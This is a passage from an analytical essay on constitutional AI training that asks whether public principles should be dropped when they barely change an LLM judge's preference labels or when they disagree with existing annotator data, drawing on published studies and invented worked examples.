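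The ranking offers thin, indirect evidence which suggests that a statement's popularity does little to predict how annotators will treat it. At least nine of the 21 statements closely match entries on the C3AI list of the most disagreed-with statements, and about four match entries on the most agreed-with list. Annotators ranked the principle against cruelty, which is on the popular list, near the top. The principle against conspiracy theories did just as well despite being on the unpopular list, while free speech, also on that list, was near the bottom.

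The ranking also changes with the question that annotators answered. PKU-SafeRLHF has human labels for which of two answers is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues compared the resulting rankings by the percentage of pairs of principles that swap places, where 0 per cent means the same order and 100 per cent a complete reversal. The helpfulness ranking differed from the overall one by 25.6 per cent, and the safety ranking by 32.1 per cent. A filter that used safety labels would therefore favour a noticeably different set of principles from one that used overall labels, even with the same judge.

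### How much depends on the judge

A principle can also score badly because the judge cannot apply it. Kyrychenko and colleagues checked for this by writing 50 examples in which one answer clearly followed a given principle and the other did not. Llama-3-8B, acting as the judge, picked the right answer 90 per cent of the time. When they paired the same examples with principles written for other examples, it still picked the original "right" answer 77.1 per cent of the time. Their explanation is that many of the principles happened to fit the other questions too. That may well be correct, but the same figure would result if the judge often picked an answer it favoured largely regardless of the principle. In that case, the narrow range of the 185 scores in C3AI, from 51 to 62.5 per cent, partly reflects the judge's bias.

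Principles that conflict with a judge's own preferences are the hardest test for it. Findeis and colleagues built such a test by flipping every human label in AlpacaEval, so that the rejected answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o wrote a short constitution to fit 65 of the flipped pairs, and judges then used it to label 65 other pairs. The researchers repeated this six times with different random samples.

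With no constitution, GPT-4o matched 27 per cent of the flipped labels, or roughly 73 per cent of the originals. With the constitution in its prompt, it matched 66 per cent of the flipped labels. A change in match can never exceed influence, so the principles together must have changed at least 39 per cent of its labels. When the researchers used all 648 pairs, half for writing the constitution and half for testing it, the match rose from 34 to 61 per cent. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, did no better than chance. Claude models did better than GPT-3.5-Turbo, though their match also fell somewhat when they applied a constitution that GPT-4o had written.

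A constitution brought GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments closer to the labels on 30 artificial pairs where the rules favoured false, useless or impolite answers, but not on realistic answers, where the differences are subtler. A principle with no measurable influence on a weak judge may therefore have a large influence on a stronger one, and a developer who attributes the low score to the principle rather than the judge may discard it needlessly.

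Repeating a principle may also affect whether a judge follows it. Findeis and colleagues normally remove near-duplicate principles, but on the flipped AlpacaEval labels their method did better when they skipped that step. They suspect that repetition makes a judge more likely to follow a principle it would otherwise tend not to follow. If they are right, merging similar public statements would most reduce the influence of ideas that the judge is least likely to follow, at least when it reads the whole list at once.

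These were lists of principles fitted to reversed labels, and most of the principles concerned answer quality rather than contested values. Both OpenAI models are also several generations old. A recent judge probably follows instructions better than GPT-4o did, but developers have also trained it further on what to prefer, so it may not follow a principle that conflicts with its training as readily.

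Even capable models interpret the same principle differently. Clifford and colleagues had six models, including GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, apply 60 principles to pairs of answers from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer 72.2 per cent of the time, and 73.0 per cent of the time with a revised set of principles.

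When one judge was rerun with the sampling temperature at zero, it gave the same verdict only 80.5 per cent of the time. If all six judges are this inconsistent, noise accounts for about 20 of the 28 points of disagreement between them, and running each judge several times would reduce it. The other 8 or so points come from real differences in how the models understand the text, which Clifford and colleagues stress.

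Model size also matters. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six judges, agreed with the others on only 65 to 67 per cent of verdicts. Without it, average agreement between judges rises to about 75 per cent. The best pair, GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3.1, agreed on 79.9 per cent, close to the rate at which one model agrees with itself when rerun. GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the older models no more often than they agreed with each other, so a newer judge's reading is not necessarily more standard.

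If two judges differ on 28 per cent of verdicts, their agreement scores for the same principle could in theory be 28 points apart. The real gap is usually much smaller because many of the differences cancel out. But the scores of the 185 principles in C3AI span only about 11 points, so changing the judge could easily move a principle from one side of a cut-off to the other.

### From single scores to whole lists

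Even if the scores were perfectly reliable, a developer would still want to know whether a list of high-scoring principles works better than a list of low-scoring ones. Clifford and colleagues compared lists extracted from preference data in the usual way with lists in which they had filtered and rewritten weak principles. Across all datasets and models, the revised lists raised the judge's agreement with human labels from 64.5 to 65.5 per cent, a gain well within the margin of error.

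In the results for DeepSeek v3.1, the two levels are only loosely connected. The figures come from pairs not used to choose the principles.

| Dataset | Average coverage | Average agreement | Match using the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 6.9% → 9.2% | 59.4% → 55.4% | 68.0% → 72.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 24.9% → 55.1% | 58.5% → 67.9% | 63.0% → 62.7% |
| PRISM | 15.6% → 36.1% | 62.5% → 54.8% | 65.7% → 68.2% |

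On Chatbot Arena, coverage doubled and agreement rose by more than 9 points, but the list as a whole did no better. On the other two datasets, agreement fell and the whole list did slightly better. Each dataset had only 128 to 400 test pairs, so the changes in the last column could be due to chance. Still, predicting those changes from average agreement would have given the wrong result on all three datasets.

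Clifford and colleagues attribute this to redundancy among principles and to how principles interact. A judge with 30 principles in its prompt has to decide which of them matter and what to do when they conflict, and the list includes no instructions for either. The judge's overall decision matched a simple majority vote of the same principles only 73.4 per cent of the time. Scores for individual principles are a better guide for training like that of Bai and colleagues, where the judge never has to combine principles.

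Some of their results favour a filter. On Chatbot Arena, majority voting grew less accurate once a list had more than 20 to 30 principles, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones. But their data also show that scores based on few pairs can be unreliable. For DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the typical principle in the original list applied to only two of the 520 training pairs (about 0.4 per cent) and was right on both. Average agreement was 88.0 per cent on the training pairs and 59.4 per cent on new ones. A model wrote these principles to explain those same training pairs, so agreement would not fall as much for public principles. Even so, a filter that keeps the highest scorers will tend to pick principles that scored well by chance.

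### What happens in the trained model

Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's full list of 58 principles and on a shortened list. They shortened the list with a technique psychologists use to trim questionnaires, which looks for questions that people answer in the same way. They had the judge apply every principle to 300 conversations and calculated how strongly the verdicts for each pair of principles correlated. They kept the 15 principles that were not redundant, stayed in the same cluster when they resampled the data, and had solid links to others. The technique does not require human labels, so it need not favour principles that agree with annotators.

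They then trained two copies of a Llama-3-8B model, one with each list, on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data and compared both with the original model.

| Benchmark | Original model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing harmless requests (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Refusing misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
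| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on the shorter list was clearly better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and did about as well on everything else. Defenders of filtering can fairly point out that dropping three quarters of the constitution did no visible damage to safety or ability. But the study does not show that the technique chose the right 15 principles, because the researchers didn't train a model on 15 randomly chosen principles for comparison. They also trained only one model per list, so part of the jailbreak result may be due to chance.

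Four of the 15 surviving principles select for the response least likely to offend a non-Western or less industrialised audience, in nearly the same words. If each principle is used to label an equal share of the pairs, the cut raised these four principles' share of the labels from 7 per cent to 27 per cent. It therefore changed the balance of the constitution as well as its length, and none of the benchmarks was designed to detect the change in balance.

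To find out whether the trained models followed particular principles, Kyrychenko and colleagues had each one answer 300 test prompts. Llama-3-8B then compared its answers with the original model's, using one principle at a time. A win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. Some of the most extreme results were:

| The principle asks for a response that... | Among the 15? | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
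|---|---|---|---|
| is least threatening or aggressive | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| avoids medical advice | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| makes the fewest unsupported assumptions | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| recognises a right to universal equality | Yes | 28.7% | 25.0% |
| is friendly and conscientious | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| puts humanity's good before the assistant's interests | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| is ethically aware without being condescending | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |

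Averaged over all 58 principles, the win rate was 45.5 per cent for the model trained on the full list and 45.9 per cent for the model trained on the shorter one. By this measure, training on a constitution made the model slightly worse at following it. Whether a principle was on the training list also made little difference. The second model did as well as the first on the principle about medical advice without having trained on it. The principle about humanity's good had nearly four times the share of labels in the shorter list, but its win rate did not change.

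One possible reason is that the principles had little influence. If Llama-3-8B produces much the same labels whichever principle it is given, removing 43 principles or quadrupling the share of one would change little in the training data. The study did not compare the model's labels with and without each principle, so this remains a guess.

The trained models also tended to do worse on principles with higher agreement scores. Most of their worst results were on principles about ethics, freedoms and rights, which had matched human choices best. They did best on many of the principles about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity, which had matched human choices least well. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that people apply abstract principles flexibly, while models do better with clear rules about what to avoid, but no person in the study applied a principle. Llama-3-8B applied them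 both times, once to existing pairs of answers and once to the trained models' answers.

A simpler explanation is that harmlessness training produced guarded answers, which easily avoid giving medical advice but seldom seem friendly or supportive of anyone's rights. The benchmarks are some evidence against this, because both trained models refused fewer harmless requests than the original model. Whatever the cause, a filter that kept the principles with the highest agreement would have kept many that this training failed to teach and dropped several on which the trained models improved.

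Buyl and colleagues found a similar gap using a different method. Their reward models learned to rank the 21 principles much as the human annotators did, with a difference of 14 to 21 per cent on Anthropic's data. The researchers then used these reward models to train two language models by reinforcement learning and asked the trained models to judge pairs of answers. Training had not brought the language models' rankings closer to the annotators'. The difference rose from 69.0 to 71.2 per cent for the Llama model and from 39.1 to 43.9 per cent for the Mistral model. However, this tested the language models only as judges, and a model may write answers that suit the annotators while still judging other models' answers as it did before training.

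## Whether a principle that barely changes labels should be dropped

If a developer can cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 without visible damage, as Kyrychenko and colleagues did, some of the 75 public principles may well do nothing either. The argument for dropping them goes like this:

1. A principle belongs in a constitution because it changes how the model behaves.
2. It changes the model's behaviour by changing labels.
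3. This principle changes hardly any labels.
4. So it is idle.
5. Keeping an idle principle has costs.
6. So the developer should drop it.

The argument doesn't depend on whether earlier annotators would have liked the principle, so it applies equally to principles that nobody objects to. A principle counts as changing "hardly any" labels only if the number it changes is no higher than the noise floor.

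The claim that principles work only through labels may have a small exception. In the first stage of Bai and colleagues' method, a model rewrites its own answers, and a principle that flips no labels might still change some of those answers. A developer who uses the public principles in both stages would need to measure their effects on both the rewritten answers and the labels.

### What an idle principle costs

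The clearest drawback of keeping idle principles is that they use up random picks that could go to principles that change labels. If 20 of the 75 public principles are idle, then for about 27 per cent of the random picks (20/75), the judge gives the same label it would have given with no principle in its prompt.

The table applies this to a training run the size of Bai and colleagues', with 182,831 harmlessness labels. The influence of 7 per cent given to each of the other 55 principles is purely illustrative.

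| | All 75 principles | Without the 20 idle ones |
|---|---|---|
| Labels made with an idle principle | about 48,800 | 0 |
| Labels per active principle | about 2,440 | about 3,320 |
| Labels that a principle flips | about 9,400 | about 12,800 |

Dropping the principles that barely change labels would give the others 36 per cent more effect on the training data. The developer could also get more flipped labels by labelling more pairs, but flipped labels would stay at about 5 per cent of the total instead of rising to 7 per cent.

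The extra weight may not be an improvement. Huang and colleagues trained their first models with too large a share of harmlessness data, and the models answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. The team found that the weighting mattered much more than they had expected. If the active principles already push the model hard in one direction, the judge's ordinary labels may help offset them.

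A longer list could also bring more conflict between principles, which Kyrychenko and colleagues call inevitable in any constitution. But if the judge gets one principle at a time, a longer list doesn't lengthen its prompt, and a principle that flips no labels cannot create new conflicts among them.

If the judge reads the whole list at once, even an irrelevant principle can interfere with its verdicts on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on one criterion at a time with its verdicts on the same criteria in a single prompt. On medical checklists, the open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7 per cent of the criteria, but only 36 per cent of the answers got the same verdict on every criterion. Repeating an unchanged prompt gave the same verdict at least 98 per cent of the time, so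 noise explains little of the difference.

The problem also grew with the number of criteria. On answers to research questions, where each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, the average shift rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. When the researchers added criteria from unrelated conversations, only 20 per cent of the answers kept all their scores. These were checklists for grading a single answer, so the figures may not apply to a choice between two. Still, they are a good reason to keep a list short if the judge has to read all of it.

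They also suggest that a principle with no influence when the judge reads it alone may still change labels by disrupting how the judge applies the rest of the list.

Finally, keeping principles that barely change labels makes the constitution misleading. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* favours written constitutions because the public can understand and debate the values that go into a model. Readers of the public constitution will naturally assume that all 75 principles shaped the model. If 20 did not, the people who proposed those 20 will wrongly believe they influenced it. Dropping the 20 would fix this, but so would publishing an influence score next to each principle.

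### Five explanations for a low score

An influence score depends on the principle, the judge and the response pairs. At least five situations can bring it close to zero, and a check can reveal each one.

| Why influence is low | Check | Result that would confirm it | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge already behaves that way | Compare the principle's verdicts with the judge's labels under no principle | The principle applies often, and nearly all its verdicts match those labels | Nothing |
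| Another principle does the same work | Score the principle alone, or remove the whole group of similar ones | Influence appears | The scoring method, or a repetitive list |
| The response pairs never raise the issue | Write prompts about the issue | Coverage and influence both rise | The response pairs |
| The wording is too vague | Ask several judges and several people which answer it favours | They disagree | The principle |
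| The judge ignores the text | Reverse the principle | The labels hardly change | The judge |

A principle may barely change labels because the judge already follows it, which is probably common for principles about basic decency. In *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models checked their own answers against a constitution and revised the ones that fell short. With a constitution about being helpful, honest and harmless, this only reduced GPT-4.1-mini's violations from 0.27 to 0.20 per cent, because the model had little to correct. With a deliberately difficult constitution of 12 principles, violations fell from 7.7 to 3.5 per cent.

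**Another principle does the same work.** This is the leave-one-out problem with near-duplicates, and it disappears when researchers score each principle alone.

A principle may barely change labels because the response pairs never raise the issue it addresses. After using shared prompts in 2023, Huang and colleagues concluded that future experiments would need prompts relevant to every principle in a given constitution. The two responses in a pair must also differ on the issue.

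One way to get answers that differ is to have a model write one that follows a principle and one that avoids it. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this for each style principle, such as "be persuasive", in *APM*, a benchmark for adapting a model's style to its user. Such pairs show whether a principle can change labels at all, but they exaggerate how often it would do so in ordinary training, where the two answers are usually more alike.

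**The wording is too vague.** The principles in the public constitution include choosing the response with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Clifford and colleagues found that broad principles often leave the real decision to the model that applies them. The judge model then picks the answer it would have picked anyway, so a vague principle scores like a clear one that the judge already follows, with high coverage and influence close to zero.

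To tell the two apart, researchers can try to write a pair of answers in which the principle favours the one the judge would otherwise reject. This is easy for "most courteous", where they can pair a polite answer that contains a mistake with a rude but correct one. For "most acceptable", people will probably disagree about which answer the principle favours, so there is no right verdict to test the judge against.

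Judges do fill such gaps without saying so. According to *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a judge can agree with a human evaluator even when the written criteria don't determine the winner, for example because they don't rank safety against brevity. When criteria conflicted, judges without a reasoning step invented majority rules. People also interpret criteria differently. When the researchers replaced raters' own scores on each criterion with the average of their peers' scores, disagreement about the better answer rose from 0.6 to 28.8 per cent over 2,707 comparisons.

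LLM judges seem to respond to the broad meaning of their instructions rather than ignore the text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested judges that decided whether content was safe under a written policy. Changing the policy from strict to lenient flipped between 32 and 71 per cent of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Moving the exceptions elsewhere in the policy without changing its meaning flipped 6 to 9 per cent. An influence of a few per cent could therefore come entirely from a principle's form.

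Judges can be sensitive to finer details, such as how a grading scale is numbered. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests this by reversing the numbers on a scale while keeping the definition of each level. A judge that followed only the definitions would give the same results once its scores were converted back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the renumbering affected every judge to some degree, even after allowing for noise.

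A judge may also reward general quality instead of what its prompt asks about. Spohn and colleagues told a model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. A judge of personalisation scored its answers at 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers.

Reversing a principle is the most direct way to check whether a judge takes it into account, but the result can mislead when the principle concerns safety. Bell and colleagues replaced "harmlessness" with "harmfulness" in a constitution and tested it on 500 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The answers became more combative, so the change clearly affected the model, but it still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. Its harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68 out of 5. A judge that never prefers a dangerous answer, even under a reversed principle, may likewise be following its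 training rather than ignoring the principle. Reversing a principle about style or length is a fairer test.

Of the five situations, only vague wording is clearly a fault in the principle itself, but a filter based only on the influence score would treat all five the same way.

### An example: access for people with disabilities

The fourteenth principle in the public constitution is to choose the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with ...". Huang and colleagues made it by merging three public statements, and the Standard constitution has no principle with this focus. The test results that follow are invented.

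Researchers give a judge 1,000 general response pairs. The judge finds that the principle applies to 12 of them, and its verdict matches the prior label on 7. Coverage is therefore 1.2 per cent and agreement is 7/12, or 58 per cent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, shows how little the second figure means. For a proportion $\hat p$ observed in $n$ cases, the 95 per cent interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

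With $n=12$, the interval for the principle's rate of agreement with the annotators runs from about 32 to 81 per cent, so the principle could disagree with them about two-thirds of the time or agree with them about four-fifths of the time.

The principle would be dropped for low coverage before anyone looked at agreement. Findeis and colleagues' default rule requires coverage of at least 10 per cent. The principle falls below even the minimums of 2 or 4 per cent that Clifford and colleagues used, depending on the model and dataset. They also required agreement of at least 55 or 60 per cent.

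They also estimated these scores on at most 100 pairs. A principle with a true coverage of 1.2 per cent has a 30 per cent chance of applying to none of 100 pairs. Clifford and colleagues recognise that finding useful principles with low coverage takes more annotated pairs, many of which will be wasted on bad principles. To narrow the interval for agreement to about 10 points either way, researchers would need about 96 pairs to which the principle applies, which at this coverage means labelling about 8,000 general pairs.

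The principle looks just as bad when measured by influence. If it flips labels only where it applies, its influence on the general pairs cannot exceed 1.2 per cent, even with a judge that always follows it. A noise floor of 4 per cent would hide an effect that small.

The researchers then write 200 prompts about accessibility, such as a request from a wheelchair user for help planning a day at a museum. The principle flips 60 labels on these prompts, an influence of 30 per cent. Reruns alone would have flipped about 8 at the same noise floor. The judge can evidently apply the principle, which was relevant to almost none of the general pairs.

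A supporter of dropping the principle can reasonably reply that training also uses general prompts, where the principle will change very few labels no matter how well it does on prompts written for it. Suppose that 1.2 per cent of the 182,831 training pairs, or about 2,190, concern accessibility. Random selection would assign this principle to one in 75 of those, or about 29 pairs. If it flips 30 per cent of them, it changes about 9 labels in the whole training set.

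But the developer could easily fix this by using the principle on all 2,190 relevant pairs, which would flip about 660 labels without adding any pairs. Other principles could not be used on those pairs, but this is a small loss because they make up only 1.2 per cent of the total. The principle scored low because of the way the program matched principles to prompts, and if the developer dropped it, the same problem would affect the next principle about a rare subject.

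In the real public model, bias fell more for disability than for most other social dimensions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain this. That is possible, but the benchmark tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks information, not whether its answers are accessible. If as few pairs were relevant to this principle as in the example, the broader principles on discrimination and equal treatment are more likely causes.

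### Principles with other uses

It is hard to deny that, in one sense, a principle exists to change behaviour, since nobody submits a statement hoping that it will have no effect. But the influence score measures only one kind of effect, an average over the current prompts with the current judge.

Averages undervalue principles for rare but grave cases. The score counts every flipped label equally, so 50 flips about tone outweigh 3 flips about suicide. Researchers could give each pair a weight $w_i$ for how serious its subject is:

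$$\text{weighted influence}(p)=\frac{\sum_{i:\,j_i(p)\neq j_i(\varnothing)} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs (again invented), 5 of which concern self-harm, and a principle flips the labels of 3 of those 5 and no others. Its plain influence is 0.3 per cent. If the self-harm pairs have a weight of 100 and all others a weight of 1, its weighted influence is 300/1,495, or 20 per cent. With a weight of 10, it would be only 2.9 per cent. The formula doesn't determine whether 10 or 100 is the better weight, but plain influence also relies on a choice, because it gives every pair a weight of 1, which is surely wrong for self-harm.

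Bell and colleagues' results show that a small change in an average score can accompany a large drop in violations. On the difficult constitution, GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65 out of 5, while the share of violations fell by more than half. GPT-4.1 scored the answers, and people agreed with its judgments about as often as they agreed with each other. This evidence is indirect because it concerns revised answers rather than labels. Not every violation was serious, since the constitutions included requests such as adding a historical parallel from a non-Western context, but the same pattern would appear if the violations were dangerous.

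A serious subject is not enough reason to keep a principle that changes no labels, even on pairs about that subject. If a judge already rejects every answer that encourages self-harm, a principle against encouraging it would change no labels. The best reason to keep such a principle is that it acts as a safeguard, since developers often replace their judges and a new one may label those pairs differently.

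Those habits can differ a lot between models. Bell and colleagues gave three models the same difficult constitution and the same prompts. Before the models checked their own answers, Mistral-7B violated the principles 4.0 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1-mini 7.7 per cent and Claude Haiku 3.5 47.3 per cent. After they checked and revised their answers, the rate fell by about 1 percentage point for Mistral and 34 for Claude. The models were writing answers rather than judging them, but a developer who had tested only Mistral could easily have concluded that the constitution had little effect.

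A developer could answer that a safeguard can be left out of training while it barely changes labels. The developer can keep it on a reserve list and rescore it whenever the judge changes, using a couple of hundred prompts on its subject. This is sound if someone reliably runs those tests, but otherwise the safeguard will be missing when a new judge makes it necessary. Keeping one principle in the random draw uses 1.3 per cent of the labels, which seems reasonable for protection against something grave. Keeping 20 principles about minor matters uses 27 per cent, which is much harder to defend.

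Principles are also useful for testing a finished model, even one that wasn't trained on them. Kyrychenko and colleagues used the 43 principles missing from their shorter list to check whether leaving a principle out of training made the model worse at following it.

Finally, the public can learn from a principle what to expect of the assistant. A user who reads that the assistant should avoid answers useful for scams learns this even if the principle never flipped a label, provided that the assistant behaves that way. These are good reasons to keep a principle that rarely changes labels in the audit and in the published document, but weaker reasons to give it a share of the training labels, which neither purpose requires.

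### Matching principles to prompts

Much of the dilution comes from picking principles at random, which developers can avoid. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, compare random picking to applying traffic law in a cybercrime case. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules, with the Collective Constitutional AI principles among its reference material, and kept the 100 that overlapped least. Their method then chooses five rules for each response pair.

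To do this, a language model first rates both answers on each rule from 0 to 1. A rule is useful if the two ratings differ a lot and the rule has something to do with the prompt, so the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

$$|\psi_i(A)-\psi_i(B)|+\gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

where $\psi_i(A)$ and $\psi_i(B)$ are the two ratings under rule $i$, $\text{sim}(x,u_i)$ is the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the text of the rule, and $\gamma$ sets how much relevance counts. Rating every pair on 100 rules would be slow, so Li and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which five the method would choose. The answer with the higher average rating on those five gets the label.

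A preference model trained on these labels ranked first for safety on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, in January 2025, ahead of more than 160 others. The training data was also new, so the ranking cannot show how much of that success came from choosing the rules well. Such a method would apply the disability principle to the museum prompt and leave it out elsewhere.

A drawback of the method for a public constitution is that it might almost never use some of the public's principles. A random draw gives every principle the same share of the labels, whereas this method gives large shares to principles on which answers often differ. "Choose the response that is least scary" resembles few prompts in meaning, so its selection would depend almost entirely on a large gap between the ratings.

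A developer who prefers equal chances could keep the random draw and add a relevance check. The judge would first decide whether the principle applies to the pair, and the program would pick another if it doesn't. When 15 per cent of the principles apply to a pair, finding one takes about seven picks on average, so the method uses more computing without giving up any public support.

Some methods already use related checks to decide whether to revise an answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), a model reasons briefly about which principles an answer violates, upholds only weakly, or doesn't involve, and then decides whether to revise it. Bell and colleagues' method skips the revision when an answer scores at least 3 out of 5 on every principle, so a principle that the model already follows adds fairly little computation.

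Either way of matching keeps a principle on a rare subject from using up labels on pairs it doesn't apply to, so low coverage is no longer a reason to drop it. There is still a case for dropping a principle that changes nothing even on relevant pairs, if the judge has been shown to follow its instructions. If the principle concerns something minor that the judge already does well, such as good manners, the developer can reasonably take it out of the random draw, as long as it stays in the audit and goes back into the draw if a new judge does badly without it. If it concerns something grave, keeping it in the draw is the better choice because doing so takes few resources.

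The argument for dropping a principle is most convincing when the principle is too vague to decide anything. If people cannot agree on even one pair of responses where "most acceptable" determines which is better, new prompts and a better judge won't give that principle any influence of its own. It is also a poor safeguard and a useless audit question, so dropping it loses nothing unless someone can find out what its proposers meant and reword it.

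## Whether disagreement with existing preference data counts against a principle

A principle can change plenty of labels and still change them in a direction that earlier annotators would have rejected. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that a developer could select the principles that best match a sample of human preferences before paying for any training. As a case for dropping a public principle, the idea runs like this:

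1. Prior preference data show what people want from an AI.
2. A good principle reproduces what people want.
3. This principle contradicts the prior data.
4. So it is probably a bad principle, and the developer should drop it.

The argument has some intuitive appeal because annotators looked at real answers, whereas participants in the 2023 process voted on one-line statements without seeing how a model would apply them. Most people have at some point supported a rule and then disliked its results.

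### The circularity charge

The main objection to this test is that it is circular. Developers asked the public for principles because they thought that they and their annotators should not decide alone how an AI behaves. Huang and colleagues made alignment with public input the goal of their method. If developers keep a public principle only when it leads a judge to the choices that annotators had already made, the annotators still have the final say.

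The usual precautions against overfitting do not detect habits that a dataset's annotators share. Clifford and colleagues filter principles on one part of a dataset, then test the remaining ones on pairs that the filter never used to see whether their scores hold up. But both sets of labels come from the same dataset, so a principle that reflects a shared habit will pass the test.

Using a model instead of human annotators makes the problem worse. When there are no human labels, Kyrychenko and colleagues would have a language model pick the better answers, guided by an objective such as putting safety before convenience. The developer chooses both the model and the objective, so a public principle would then have to agree with the developer.

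A principle that matches the existing preference data on every pair it covers may add nothing, since the developer already has those labels and could train on them directly. But if the annotators made a systematic mistake, a principle that would correct it contradicts the labels on exactly the pairs where it is most useful, and the filter drops the principle.

A mistake of this kind appears in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though their detailed instructions warned them that the model invents links. Suppose that 50 pairs each include one answer with an invented link, and that the annotators chose that answer in 35 of them. A principle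 against citing sources that do not exist would match only 15 of the 50 labels, or 30 per cent. Any filter that requires a principle to match more labels than it contradicts would discard this one, even though the error is in the labels.

The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because a principle that closely agrees with existing preference data can still be useful. If a judge with no principle in its prompt matches only 150 of the 200 labels the principle covers, adding a principle that matches all 200 can correct the other 50 choices. The principle also applies to new prompts that no annotator has labelled, and the public can read it. But for those 200 pairs, it gives the judge no information that wasn't already in the annotators' choices.

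The cut-off determines how serious the circularity is. A filter that ranks public principles by agreement and keeps the top 20 gives the annotators a lot of control over which principles are kept. One that only flags principles with 20 or 30 per cent agreement gives the public far more say, though it would still flag the principle against invented sources.

### Who labelled the data

Circularity would matter less if the annotators represented the public well. HH-RLHF is a natural dataset for checking this, because Kyrychenko et al. and Buyl et al. both used its harmlessness labels.

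Anthropic recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and Upwork, a site for freelancers. The researchers identified the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not check anyone's labels when making the selection.

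The group of regular workers later settled at around 30, and 28 of them answered a demographic survey. None was over 54, and 20 had a college or graduate degree. One was Black and one was Hispanic. A larger and less regular group mostly tried to provoke harmful answers. Of the 115 in this group who answered the survey, 82 per cent were white and two were 65 or older. The 1,002 participants in the 2023 public process were far more representative, except that they were screened for interest in AI.

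The annotators had little guidance on values. For helpfulness, they talked with the model and chose the "more helpful and honest" of two answers at each turn. The researchers also gave them a page of more detailed advice, which compared a good answer to one from a friend or an expert and called for politeness and for refusals of highly inappropriate requests. Otherwise the researchers largely let people use their own intuitions. They wanted to test training techniques, and they state that they were not trying to define or prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. Using the labels as a standard for public values therefore goes beyond their intended purpose.

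To produce the harmlessness labels, workers tried to make the model behave badly and then chose the *more harmful* of two answers, so the other answer counts as the preferred one. Nobody asked them which answer would best help a person in difficulty. Bai, Jones and colleagues thought this approach was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. A public principle about treating distressed users with patience, for example, would be tested on conversations in which the "user" was usually a paid worker trying to provoke bad behaviour.

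Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the workers' labels on only about 63 per cent of a sample of about 320 comparisons. A principle that reproduced the researchers' choices perfectly would therefore have matched only about 63 per cent of those labels. The best score in C3AI was about the same, at 62.5 per cent, though C3AI averaged over several datasets. Bai, Jones and colleagues suspect that their sample was unusually difficult, because their preference model also did worse on it than on the rest of the test data.

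Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected its labellers partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers. This probably made the labels more consistent, but it also made them less independent of the developer. PRISM is much broader, with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, and about 60 per cent of its conversations are about values or controversial subjects. A mismatch with PRISM is therefore better evidence about a contested principle than a mismatch with HH-RLHF, but PRISM's participants did not vote on the principle and may not share the views of those who did.

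### Whether labels and votes record real preferences

Even a perfectly representative group of annotators may not supply what the argument needs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels do not record a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into these kinds:

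- a non-attitude, where the annotator has no preference and answers because the task demands it
- a constructed preference, which the annotator forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artefact, for instance when the annotator misreads the task
- a genuine preference, which tends to stay the same over time and under different wordings.

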